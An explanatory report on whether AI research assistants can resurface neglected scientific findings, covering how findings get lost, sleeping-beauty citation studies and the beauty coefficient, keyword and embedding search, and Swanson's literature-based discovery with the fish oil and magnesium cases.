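# Can AI research assistants resurface neglected or forgotten scientific findings?

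## How do findings get forgotten, and how does an AI research assistant search?

A neglected finding is a published or recorded result that is unknown to people who could use it. Findings are easy to lose because the scientific literature is so large. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from a company that makes literature-search software, estimates that around 100 million papers have been published, far more than any team could read even within its own discipline.

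An AI research assistant is a language-model system that people use to find, read, summarise or cite scientific work. Some assistants search live, while others answer only from what the model learned in training. Both kinds might help resurface neglected findings, because they can process far more text than a person can read and can match a question to a paper written in unfamiliar terms. They might also make the neglect worse by returning the same famous papers to everyone or by repeating an old result without its source. The outcome depends largely on why a finding was forgotten and how the assistant searches for it.

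### Why findings go missing

There are roughly five ways to lose a finding, and they overlap.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas is the usual example of a paper that went unread. Bawden (2004), in *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge*, recounts that Mendel presented his results in 1865 and published them the next year, but biologists largely ignored them until about 1900. They regarded him as an intrusive amateur, were confused by his mathematics, and did not see what hybrid peas had to do with inheritance. Specialists in citation data use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that is barely cited for years and then heavily cited. Many obscure papers, however, deserve their obscurity because they are poor.

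Other findings are hard to find because they are described in another field's vocabulary. *Eigenvectors from eigenvalues* (Denton, Parke and colleagues, 2019) traces the history of one formula about matrices, which are grids of numbers. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The formula gives the size of each component of an eigenvector from eigenvalues alone. Carl Jacobi noted a version in 1834, and people then rediscovered it about half a dozen times, in fields as far apart as chemical graph theory and neutrino physics. Three of the survey's four researchers were the latest to rediscover it, in 2019. They could not find the formula in earlier work, and in the two months after they posted it online they heard of only one previous appearance. After a popular science article came out, readers wrote in and the list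 of references grew to about 50. The formula was hard to search for because it had no standard name or notation, and the obvious search terms ("eigenvector", "eigenvalue") appear in a vast number of mathematics papers.

Sometimes both halves of a finding are well known, but nobody has put them together. In the 1980s, Don Swanson noticed that a lack of magnesium produces symptoms like those of migraine, and that no paper had connected the research on magnesium with the research on migraine. He proposed magnesium as a treatment and, according to Elicit, clinical trials later supported the idea. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists other forms, such as a refutation that nobody has connected to the hypothesis it refutes, or a series of weak tests whose results nobody has combined.

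Findings also get missed when they are outside the indexes that people search, or outside their reach, because of language, format or price. Chinese-language journals carried important papers on bird flu infections in pigs, and the World Health Organization at first missed them, according to *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*. Bawden once found an important fact about a chemical hazard only in an outdated printed reference book that had survived by luck. In 1982 German researchers reported Ebola antibodies in 26 of 433 Liberians and warned health workers there to expect cases. When Liberian officials came across the paper in 2015, after the epidemic had struck, they knew of no senior colleague who had heard of it, according to *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then*, a report from CIDRAP, a disease-research centre in Minnesota. A publisher's website listed the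 paper at 31 dollars for three and a half pages, a price criticised in the blog post *32 year old elsevier paper could have averted ebola* (2015). The evidence was somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the researchers acknowledged doubts in the 1982 paper about how specific the antibody test was.

Finally, people can lose knowledge they once had. The Royal Navy adopted citrus fruit against scurvy in the 1790s. Yet BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* quotes a naval surgeon on Robert Scott's 1911 Antarctic expedition as saying, "There was little scurvy in Nelson's days; but the reason is not ...". The records still existed, but rival theories had displaced the old answer, including the idea that tinned food contained a poison. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) dates general agreement that a vitamin deficiency causes scurvy to about 1920.

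### How an assistant produces a reference

A language model can produce a reference most quickly from memory. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text well, and titles that appear in many documents have a strong effect on those numbers. When someone asks for references, the model generates text in the form of a reference without looking anything up.

References that a model recalls from memory are often wrong. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields without a search tool and checked the answers against three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references matched no real work. The models were mostly small and cheap, and none is among the strongest available now, so these rates will soon be out of date. A more useful finding is that all ten models did worse when asked for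 recent work than for seminal work, probably because many other documents repeat the titles of seminal papers. Naser also cites a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o made up 28 to 29% of its references on less familiar psychiatric disorders, compared with 6% on major depression. Few other documents mention a neglected paper, so a model's memory is one of the worst places to look for one.

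Some of the invented references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and estimated that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 references to non-existent works in 2025. They counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, because a real paper missing from the databases fails the same check as an invented one. When Naser had a sample of 75 supposedly invented references looked up on the web, 8 turned out to be real. A correct reference to an obscure paper can therefore be mistaken for an invented one.

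An assistant with a search tool queries an index, a stored catalogue of papers that a program can scan quickly. The older method is keyword search, and its standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. It fails when the searcher and the author use different words for the same thing. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) found that BM25 missed the right passage in its top 1,000 results for 988 of the 6,980 questions in a widely used web-search set, or about one in seven. Those questions covered everyday topics rather than scientific ones.

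The newer method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that a program can match texts that share no words. *Semantic Search*, part of the documentation for the large open research index OpenAlex, gives the example query "predicting drug toxicity from molecular structure". Toxicologists call this kind of work QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship), a term the searcher may not know. A keyword search of titles would miss a hypothetical paper called "A QSAR model of liver injury by small compounds", because the title shares no words with the query.

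An embedding model turns the paper into a list of numbers in advance, usually several hundred of them, and turns the query into another list when it arrives. Training has pushed texts with related meanings towards similar lists. The program then compares directions, using a measure called cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point exactly the same way. With made-up lists of only two numbers, the query might be (0.8, 0.6), the QSAR paper (0.6, 0.8) and a paper called "Predicting drug prices" (0.96, −0.28). Each list has length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products of matching entries:

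- QSAR paper: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Drug prices paper: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.60

The QSAR paper ranks first. Keyword search would have preferred the paper on prices, which shares two words with the query.

Embeddings do badly with proper names and with jargon that was rare in their training data, and on specialised collections BM25 still beats many of them, as *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) notes. This matters for old and obscure work, because an embedding search may well miss a term that a forgotten author coined and nobody else adopted. Many systems therefore run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the rankings. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) does this for particle-detector papers, using keywords to catch acronyms and embeddings to catch paraphrases.

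A deep research agent plans and runs many searches, reads the results and writes a report. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) has published an unusually open account of the search loop in its Paper Finder, which returns a list of papers rather than a report. A language model rewrites the user's question in several ways. The program sends each version to three embedding indexes, sends a keyword query to a fourth service, and adds papers that many of the returned passages cite. A language model then judges each candidate against each part of the question. In the next round, the model writes new queries using the wording of the best papers found so far, and the program follows citations to the works those papers cite and the later works that cite them. The loop stops when it has found enough good papers or scanned too many.

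This is much closer to how a good human searcher behaves, and borrowing words from papers already found addresses the vocabulary problem, but the agent must first find a relevant paper to borrow from. Ai2 lists questions from users who lack the right vocabulary among the cases Paper Finder still found hard. Following citations has a similar limit. If nobody has cited a paper, the agent can reach it through citations only by first finding a work that the paper cites. In the eigenvector case, Denton and colleagues thought exploring citations by hand was the only obvious way to find other appearances of the formula. But the citation links between them were so sparse that a searcher who started from one cluster of papers would have missed most of the others.

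### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. If 40 relevant papers exist and a search returns 50 papers, 20 of them relevant, recall is 20/40, or 50%, and precision is 20/50, or 40%.

Precision usually falls as recall rises. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built a system that follows bibliographies from one paper to the next. They tested it on 250 computer science papers, counting the works each paper cited as the relevant ones. Among the best version's top 20 results, precision was 16.8% and recall 9.6%. Among its top 1,000, recall rose to 51.9% and precision fell to 1.9%. Recall passed 80% only at around 10,000 results, too many for anyone to read. Recall from plain keyword search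 never got much past 15%. Some products also limit recall by returning few results. When Elicit asked rival search tools for up to 200 results per question, one called Consensus returned at most 20. If 100 relevant papers exist, a list of 20 cannot exceed 20% recall.

These numbers have a deeper problem when it comes to neglected findings. Nobody has a full list of the relevant papers, so testers use an existing list, often a paper's own references. If the people who compiled the list didn't know of a finding, it won't be there, so a tool loses precision by retrieving it and isn't penalized for missing it. Sahu and colleagues give another reason to distrust such lists. A language-model judge rated only 51% of the human authors' citations as at least moderately relevant to the topic, compared with 86 to 88% for their best automated rankings.

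### Four links in a chain

For an assistant to resurface a neglected finding, four things have to happen. The finding must be in the index, or in the training data if the model works from memory. The search must retrieve it. The assistant must select it from the results. Finally, the assistant or its user must recognise what it is and credit it. Davies (1990) argued in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information* that gaps in what databases cover and in what searches retrieve will hide some knowledge and make some old inferences look new.

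The overall chance is the product of four conditional chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(resurfaces) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved, if indexed) × P(selected, if retrieved) × P(recognised and credited, if selected)

If the four links had invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the chance of recovering the finding would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The finding would stay lost about nine times in ten, even though no single link looks hopeless. Completing the index would raise the 0.8 to 1, but the total only to about 0.14. Making recognition perfect as well would bring the total to 0.15. Even with the other three links perfect, the total cannot exceed 0.3 while selection stays at 0.3. Doubling only the chance of selection, to 0.6, would give about 0.22, which is more than the other two repairs achieve together.

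Real systems can miss findings at several steps. Coverage, the share of existing scientific work that an index or a model's training data contains, is harder to measure than it seems. Ai2's *Agent Tools* page describes a catalogue of more than 225 million papers, of which about 12 million, roughly 5%, are searchable in full text. Elicit leaves out books and dissertations, and uses only the title and abstract when it cannot open the whole paper. Most papers that used the eigenvector formula did not mention it in the title or abstract, so an index limited to those parts can include the paper but miss the finding. At the selection step, Paper Finder's final ranking favors recent and highly cited papers. This is sensible for most users, but it adds to the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known work to attract more attention because it is well known.

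The four chances also have to be specific to neglected findings. A tool's average recall mostly reflects well-indexed papers that other papers cite, and an obscure paper probably has a lower chance than average at every link. Findings like the magnesium and migraine connection are harder still, because the tool must surface two papers. If each had the 0.11 chance above and the two were independent, both would surface about one time in a hundred.

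## How often does science recognise a paper decades late?

Eugene Garfield owned the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, so he had a stake in whether good papers go uncited. If they often do, citation counts are a poor way to judge scientists, and critics of such counts could use Mendel as an example. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) traces Garfield's interest to a 1970 note about Mendel, and the phrase "delayed recognition" to his 1980 essay. Garfield asked readers of his magazine, *Current Contents*, to send in candidates, which he checked against the index. By 1990 he had a numerical test, under which a paper qualified if it had ten citations or fewer at age ten and ten times as many at age 20.

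In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) examined 450,000 papers from 1980 and found only 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, that other researchers had ignored at first and later cited heavily. One explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride glows yellow. It had two citations by 1992, then received 20 to 30 a year from 1996. Another, written in German, described a new kind of urological stent. It had two citations until 1989 and about a hundred more after that.

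The subject took off anyway, because in the same year Anthony van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) gave it a better name. Van Raan, a physicist at Leiden University who studies citation data, used three criteria:

- **Length of sleep:** how many years the quiet period lasts. He tried periods of five to ten years.
- **Depth of sleep:** how few citations the paper gets during that period. An average of at most one a year is deep sleep, and one to two a year is less deep.
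- **Intensity of awakening:** how many citations a year the paper gets in the four years afterwards.

He excluded self-citations. Out of about a million papers from 1988, he found 48 that slept deeply for ten years and then collected at least 21 citations in the next four. Another 311 did the same after a less deep sleep. He also fitted a formula to the counts, in which the number of sleeping beauties is proportional to (length)^−2.7 × (citations during sleep)^2.5 × (citations after waking)^−6.6. Doubling the length of sleep therefore divides the number of cases by about 6.5, while doubling the citations after waking divides it by about 97.

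### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have reached very different rates, mostly because they set different thresholds for late recognition. The figure of 60 comes from *Better late than never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003), a longer study that counted papers with at most one citation in their first three years. The figure fell to 16 when the researchers instead required at most two citations in the first five years.

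Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, also looked at papers from 1980, but only in the natural sciences. They followed the papers until 2015 rather than 2000, used a looser definition, and found a rate more than five times as high. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, instead asked what share of physics papers that had already slept for ten years later woke.

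| Study | Papers examined | What counted | Cases | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | about 450,000 from 1980 | at most 1 citation in three years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 60 | 1.3 |
| Van Raan, 2004 | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | at most 10 citations in ten years, then at least 21 in four | 48 | 0.5 |
| Van Raan, 2015 | 1,035,533 physics papers already asleep for ten years | at most 1 citation a year for ten years, then at least 5 a year for ten | 389 | 3.8 |
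| Ye and Bornmann | 166,870 in natural sciences from 1980 | at most 2 citations a year for ten years or more, then over 20 in four years | 126 | 7.6 |

All of these rates are below one in a thousand, and the rate is much lower for papers that initially receive no citations. Van Raan found that of 555,276 physics papers that went uncited for ten years, three averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years.

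### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure that did not depend on such cut-offs. Their beauty coefficient, B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line. The line runs from the number of citations in the year of publication (year 0) up to the number in the paper's best year. For each year until that peak, one takes the height of the line, subtracts the actual citations, and divides by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

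B = sum from t = 0 to t = m of [c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m − cₜ] / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and m is the peak year.

Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gap is 2 in year 1, 4 in year 2, and so on up to 18 in year 9, then 0 in year 10. The divisor is 1 in years 1 to 9, so B = 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations grow steadily from 0 to 20 over the same ten years stays on the line and has B = 0. A paper with an early burst of citations can have a negative B.

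Because of the division, a few early citations lower B sharply. If the first paper had received two citations a year in years 1 to 9, its B would drop from 90 to 36.

B has no cut-offs, but it conflates how long a paper was neglected with how heavily it was cited afterwards. A paper with no citations in years 0 and 1 and 180 in year 2 also has B = 90, although recognition after two years is hardly late. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko point out in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) that users still have to decide how high a B is high enough. Ke and colleagues concede that comparing papers from different fields or periods is risky, because citation habits differ.

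They calculated B for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society and 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a database covering most fields. The values ranged continuously across several orders of magnitude, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. There is therefore no single figure for how often science recognises a paper late, because the figure depends on the cutoff chosen. In the Web of Science, the top 0.1% began at a B of about 90.5, so the made-up paper above would just miss it. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), a magazine article, credits this study with raising van Raan's estimate at least 100-fold, but Ke and colleagues gave no such figure.

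To test whether the late bursts could be luck, Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among the physics papers at random, keeping each paper's total the same and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B was 30 in the shuffled data and 1,722 in the real data. A second simulation, in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have, also did not produce the extreme values. Some papers therefore take off late for reasons that simple models of citation leave out.

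Physics, chemistry and mathematics supplied many of the top 0.1%, and medicine, surgery and statistics also ranked high. The ranking partly reflects field size, because it uses each field's share of all sleeping beauties rather than the proportion of the field's papers that are sleeping beauties. The social sciences had cases too, including Abraham Maslow's 1943 paper on human motivation.

A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces has the highest B, 11,600. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide by William Hummers and Richard Offeman is second, at 10,769. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to sets of points is sixth, at 3,978. Ke and colleagues date an awakening to the year when the citation curve lies farthest from the straight line, which gives 2002 for Freundlich's and Pearson's papers and 2007 for the graphite oxide recipe.

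### What wakes a paper

Late recognition usually comes when people in another field start to need the paper. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Three *Physical Review* papers among the top 15 in the Web of Science did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from physics journals, because most of the late citations came from elsewhere.

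New techniques and materials create much of this demand. The graphite oxide recipe became useful when researchers wanted to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years* links other papers near the top of the list to self-cleaning surfaces and gold nanoparticles. Citations to eight of the top 15 papers began rising sharply between 2002 and 2007, which fits the growth of nanotechnology. Online archives may also have helped by making old papers easier to find and cite, but Ke and colleagues did not test that.

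Sometimes even the discoverers know of no use for what they have found. Osamu Shimomura and his colleagues reported a glowing jellyfish protein in 1962 and had 85,000 jellyfish caught over the next 19 years to study it. Shimomura later admitted he had known of no use for it. In 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that the protein could mark cells in living organisms, and citations of the early papers rose sharply, Works in Progress reports.

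Chalfie's paper is what specialists call a "prince", the later work whose citation draws attention to the sleeping beauty. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, developed a way to find such pairs in citation data. In their account, the old paper looks like any other until the prince cites it. Researchers then begin citing the two together, and a new field may grow around the pair.

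Researchers who bring a neglected paper to attention may not have found it by searching. Van Raan's most extreme case of delayed recognition was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, which went ten years without a citation and then received 64 in four years. Joseph Polchinski had come upon the same phenomenon independently in 1995. A colleague then remembered the Romans paper, probably because it came from the institute in Santa Barbara where they worked. Without that colleague, the paper might well have remained neglected while its main idea became famous.

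Documents other than research papers can also be princes. Van Raan found that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics woke when a patent mentioned them, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. In clinical medicine, reviews, treatment guidelines and books may also wake them, according to *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019), though the evidence for this is a single case. An assistant that follows only citations between papers would therefore miss some of the routes by which old work comes back.

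More than half of the sleeping beauties in van Raan's 2015 study were application-oriented. One was a 1994 paper from the Japanese telephone company NTT about flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms. Hardly anyone cited it until almost 15 years later, when research on graphene made such sheets interesting.

Easier access to old papers should change how often papers are recognised late, but it is unclear whether the rate would rise or fall. Qing Ke told Scientific American that sleeping beauties would probably become more common as the literature became easier to reach. Van Raan considered the opposite argument, that better access should leave fewer sleeping beauties because papers go unnoticed when nobody can find them. Both could be right. Better search would bring more old papers to light and leave fewer new ones neglected, so the number of late recognitions would rise at first even as neglect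 declined.

### Late citations without a lost finding

A high B shows that a paper's citations came late, but not that anyone had forgotten its finding. Pearson's 1901 paper described what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. Works in Progress points out that basic statistics courses were teaching the method long before the paper "woke" in 2002. People used it without citing Pearson. The same is true of Ronald Fisher's exact test and the Monte Carlo method, which also come from papers with a high B.

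The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on the completeness of quantum mechanics is a different sort of exception, because physicists knew about it all along. It made a headline in the *New York Times* and led to a long argument with Niels Bohr. Its citations stayed low for decades because nobody could yet test the question in a laboratory, so better search would have done little to raise them.

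Francis Peyton Rous's work is closer to real neglect. In 1911 he reported that an extract from one chicken's tumour, filtered to remove cells and bacteria, gave cancer to another chicken. The cause was a virus, but he could not isolate it. Scientists did not see the importance of the work until after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. Even here, finding the paper sooner might not have been enough without the laboratory methods to follow it up.

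Garfield's own 1980 essay was also recognised late. Mir and Ausloos traced its citations using three citation databases and Garfield's own archive. Excluding his self-citations, the essay had 10 citations by the end of 2004 and then 20 from 2007 to 2010. They conclude that it slept for 28 years and calculate a B of 145 or 160, depending on which of two equally good years counts as the peak.

Garfield's essay is a borderline case of delayed recognition. Its twenty citations in four years are one short of the lowest band that van Raan counted in 2004. The essay also fails Garfield's own test, because that test included self-citations and 16 of the essay's first 21 citations were his own. Van Raan's article seems to have been the "prince" that drew attention to the essay, although it did not cite it. About three-quarters of the papers that cited Garfield's essay after 2004 also cited van Raan.

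A paper can also look neglected because a database has recorded its citations wrongly. Mir and Ausloos recount that the Web of Science, which grew out of Garfield's index, once credited the citations of 52 of his magazine's articles from 1980 to a single editorial about a new office building.

### The papers still asleep

These counts include only papers that were eventually recognised. Ke and colleagues excluded papers with no citations, which made up 12.8 million (36%) of the 35.2 million papers in their Web of Science data. Of the papers from 1980 that Glänzel and colleagues studied, 21.5% still had no citations after 20 years. Many of these uncited papers are surely poor or trivial, but some may be good, and citation data cannot show how many.

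Van Raan identified 48 deep sleepers from 1988, but we can't tell from citation records how many of that year's sleeping papers deserved attention. If 50 did, science recovered nearly all of them, but if 5,000 did, it recovered only about 1%.

Glänzel and Garfield concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. But they used later citations to decide which papers were significant, so their method would miss any good paper that nobody ever cited. Van Raan has said that most unnoticed papers will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting", as Pesquisa FAPESP reports. That is plausible, but checking it would mean reading a sample of uncited papers and judging which deserve attention, which is difficult.

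Papers that go uncited in their first few years rarely become highly cited. About 25% of all the 1980 papers had more than 15 citations by 2000, compared with 0.3% of those with none by the end of 1984. This could be because nearly all the uncited papers were bad, or because readers found new papers mainly through the references in others, so a paper with no citations went unnoticed whatever its quality.

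Studies that follow papers for only a short time also miss those that take longest to be recognised. The top 15 papers in Ke and colleagues' list all went unrecognised for at least 46 years. A 20-year study would have recorded all of them as never recognised.

One way to reduce the bias is to group papers by their content at publication, then compare how each group did. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with 34 million papers in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*. They built a network linking concepts that had appeared in the same paper, then looked for papers whose new link completed a ring of concepts with no links across the middle. One was Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules could solve a route-finding problem. It joined the two ends of a chain that ran through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits, and left an obvious gap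 for others to fill.

Only 0.84% of papers opened such a gap. They received fewer citations than other papers in the first five years but more over 20 years, and they were 57% more likely than papers with no new pairing of concepts to end up in the most-cited 1% for their field and year. Because the sorting did not depend on later success, the comparison includes gap-opening papers that were never widely cited. This is decent evidence that science is slow to recognise such papers, and that ranking recent papers by early citations will tend to rank them low. But the comparison measures value in citations, so it cannot show how much good work was never recognised.

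The same bias makes famous sleeping beauties a poor test for AI research assistants. Pearson's paper is now heavily cited and one of the best known in statistics, so finding it today doesn't show that a tool can find neglected work. A fair test would have to hide from the tool everything that happened after the paper's awakening.

Counting single papers also misses findings that depend on two papers together. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko examined 940 million pairs of papers that later papers had cited together. They looked for pairs that researchers rarely cited together for at least ten years, until at least 20 papers cited both in a single year. They found 1,196 such pairs, involving 1,267 different papers. Only 128 of those papers were sleeping beauties on their own. In most cases, researchers already knew both papers but took a decade or more to connect them.

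## Can a computer join published findings that nobody has put together?

An ordinary search engine cannot return a connection like the one Don Swanson drew between magnesium and migraine, because no single document contains it. Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, worked out a method for finding such connections by combining findings from different documents. Researchers call the systematic search for these connections, usually with a computer, literature-based discovery.

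### The ABC model

Swanson's reasoning uses three terms. Let C be a problem, such as a disease, and A something that might affect it, such as a food or a drug. Some papers link C to B, which might be a symptom or a process in the body. Other papers, in a different field, link A to B. If no paper links A to C, "A affects C" is a possible new hypothesis.

Researchers can use the model in two ways. In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects a connection between a particular A and C, and looks for Bs that would explain it. In open discovery, the researcher names only the disease, C, then looks for promising Bs and for As connected to them. Open discovery is much harder, because almost anything could be the A.

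Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser later automated part of the work in a program called Arrowsmith, which compares the titles of two sets of papers and lists the terms they share. Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that the program still relied heavily on human judgement. People had to compile a list of several thousand uninformative words for it to ignore, and an expert had to review what was left.

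### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson worked out his first case by hand from the titles of papers. The case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. He noticed that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood, and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clump together easily. Papers on diet reported that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both the viscosity and the clumping, so he suggested that fish oil might help.

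Cestnik, Kastrin and colleagues (2025), in *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines*, repeated the case as closed discovery, using code that anyone can run:

1. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for titles published up to the end of November 1985, when Swanson formed his hypothesis. They found 1,273 papers with "Raynaud" in the title and 153 with "fish oil".
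2. They removed any paper that appeared in both sets, so that only indirect links remained.
3. They split the titles into single words and two-word phrases, which gave 4,554 different terms for Raynaud's and 1,059 for fish oil.
4. They kept the terms that appeared in both lists. There were 27.

Swanson had used three of the 27 as links: "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", which is how readily blood vessels narrow or widen.

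The program usefully reduced more than 5,500 terms to a list that a person can read in a minute. But the researchers had told it to look at fish oil, so the exercise doesn't show that a computer could have come up with fish oil itself. The list also doesn't show the direction of each effect. "Blood viscosity" would have appeared on it even if fish oil thickened the blood, and the sensible prediction would then be that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse. Somebody has to read the papers to find the direction, and can easily get it wrong. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, reverse both directions, saying that blood is thin in Raynaud's and that fish oil thickens it. The two errors cancel out, so their argument still appears to work.

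The main clinical evidence came from a small trial at Albany Medical College, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, then chilled their hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, benefited. At a later visit, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

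In a short letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. Later papers on literature-based discovery often say that clinical research confirmed the hypothesis. That is a rather strong claim for a trial with 32 patients and p-values of 0.04 and 0.05. The Albany researchers also had their own reason to try fish oil, which was known to improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they may well have reached the idea without Swanson. If so, the trial is decent evidence that joining separate literatures can produce a sensible hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis would otherwise have stayed undiscovered.

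### Magnesium and migraine

Cestnik and colleagues reproduced Swanson's magnesium and migraine case as open discovery, starting from migraine alone. They took 1,156 migraine papers published before 1988 and the standard subject headings that indexers attach to medical papers. They found 1,812 different headings and kept only certain types, such as proteins and disease processes, which left 116.

From these they picked three Bs: narrowing of the blood vessels, platelet clumping, and spreading cortical depression, a slow wave of reduced activity across the surface of the brain. They searched PubMed again for each B and kept the headings that appeared in all three searches. This left ten candidates, with calcium and magnesium ranked highest. Four papers had already linked calcium to migraine but none had linked magnesium to it, so magnesium was the new hypothesis.

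This is closer to real discovery than the fish oil exercise, but the researchers knew the answer when they chose the filters and the three Bs. Another of their replications, of a proposed link between autism and a protein called calcineurin, shows how much such choices can matter. At one point an expert chose three terms to follow up from a ranked list of 495, and one of them was 377th. Someone working down the list from the top, without knowing where it led, would have had to consider hundreds of other terms first.

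### Why the method stalled

Indirect links multiply quickly. If each concept links directly to 1,000 others, up to a million concepts are two steps from the starting point, and hardly any are worth testing.

A program can find them all with a matrix M that has one row and one column for every concept. The entry mᵢⱼ is positive if some paper links concept i to concept j, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

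(M²)ᵢⱼ = sum over k of mᵢₖ × mₖⱼ

(M²)ᵢⱼ is positive whenever at least one concept k has links to both i and j. The candidates for discovery are the pairs for which (M²)ᵢⱼ is positive and mᵢⱼ is zero. If i is Raynaud's disease, j is fish oil and k is blood viscosity, then mᵢₖ × mₖⱼ is positive while mᵢⱼ is zero, so the pair is a candidate.

Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, did this for medical papers published from 2000 to 2005. When they counted two concepts as linked if both appeared in the same abstract, they got 14.6 billion candidate pairs. Using titles alone gave 787 million. They also tried a program that extracts statements such as "X treats Y", which avoids many accidental pairings. On papers from 1960 to 1985 it produced 1.78 billion candidates. Merging synonyms and removing unhelpful types of concept cut that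 to 224 million, which would take one person about 425 years to check at one a minute, day and night.

*Avoiding background knowledge* points out that many candidates are background knowledge that papers leave unstated. The problem is less severe for a researcher who starts from one disease. Preiss and Stevenson (2017) found in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* that the list for a single term can be manageable. Even so, the number of shared terms grows rapidly with the amount of text. In the fish oil case, which used only titles, 3 of the 27 shared terms were useful links, or one in nine. In the autism case, which also used abstracts, 13 of the 46,473 shared terms were useful links, or about one in 3,600.

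Fixed vocabularies caused a different problem by separating closely related terms. Many systems replace words with codes from a medical thesaurus so that they don't confuse "cold" the illness with "cold" the temperature. The thesaurus that Preiss and Stevenson used has separate codes for "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon", so a link recorded under one does not count for the other. In their 2017 test, the only one-step links between Raynaud disease and fish oil were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Filtering removed both terms, so the system no longer connected fish oil to Raynaud disease, which is the field's most famous discovery. Two years earlier, Preiss and colleagues had recovered "blood viscosity" as a link after merging the two codes.

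This weakness is worst for neglected findings. A thesaurus covers well-studied subjects best, and it may have no code for a term that one forgotten author coined. Rare concepts are hard to link even when they have a code. Preiss and Stevenson could not reproduce a known link between schizophrenia and an enzyme in one step, because the enzyme appeared in very few papers and their extraction program had found only one statement about it.

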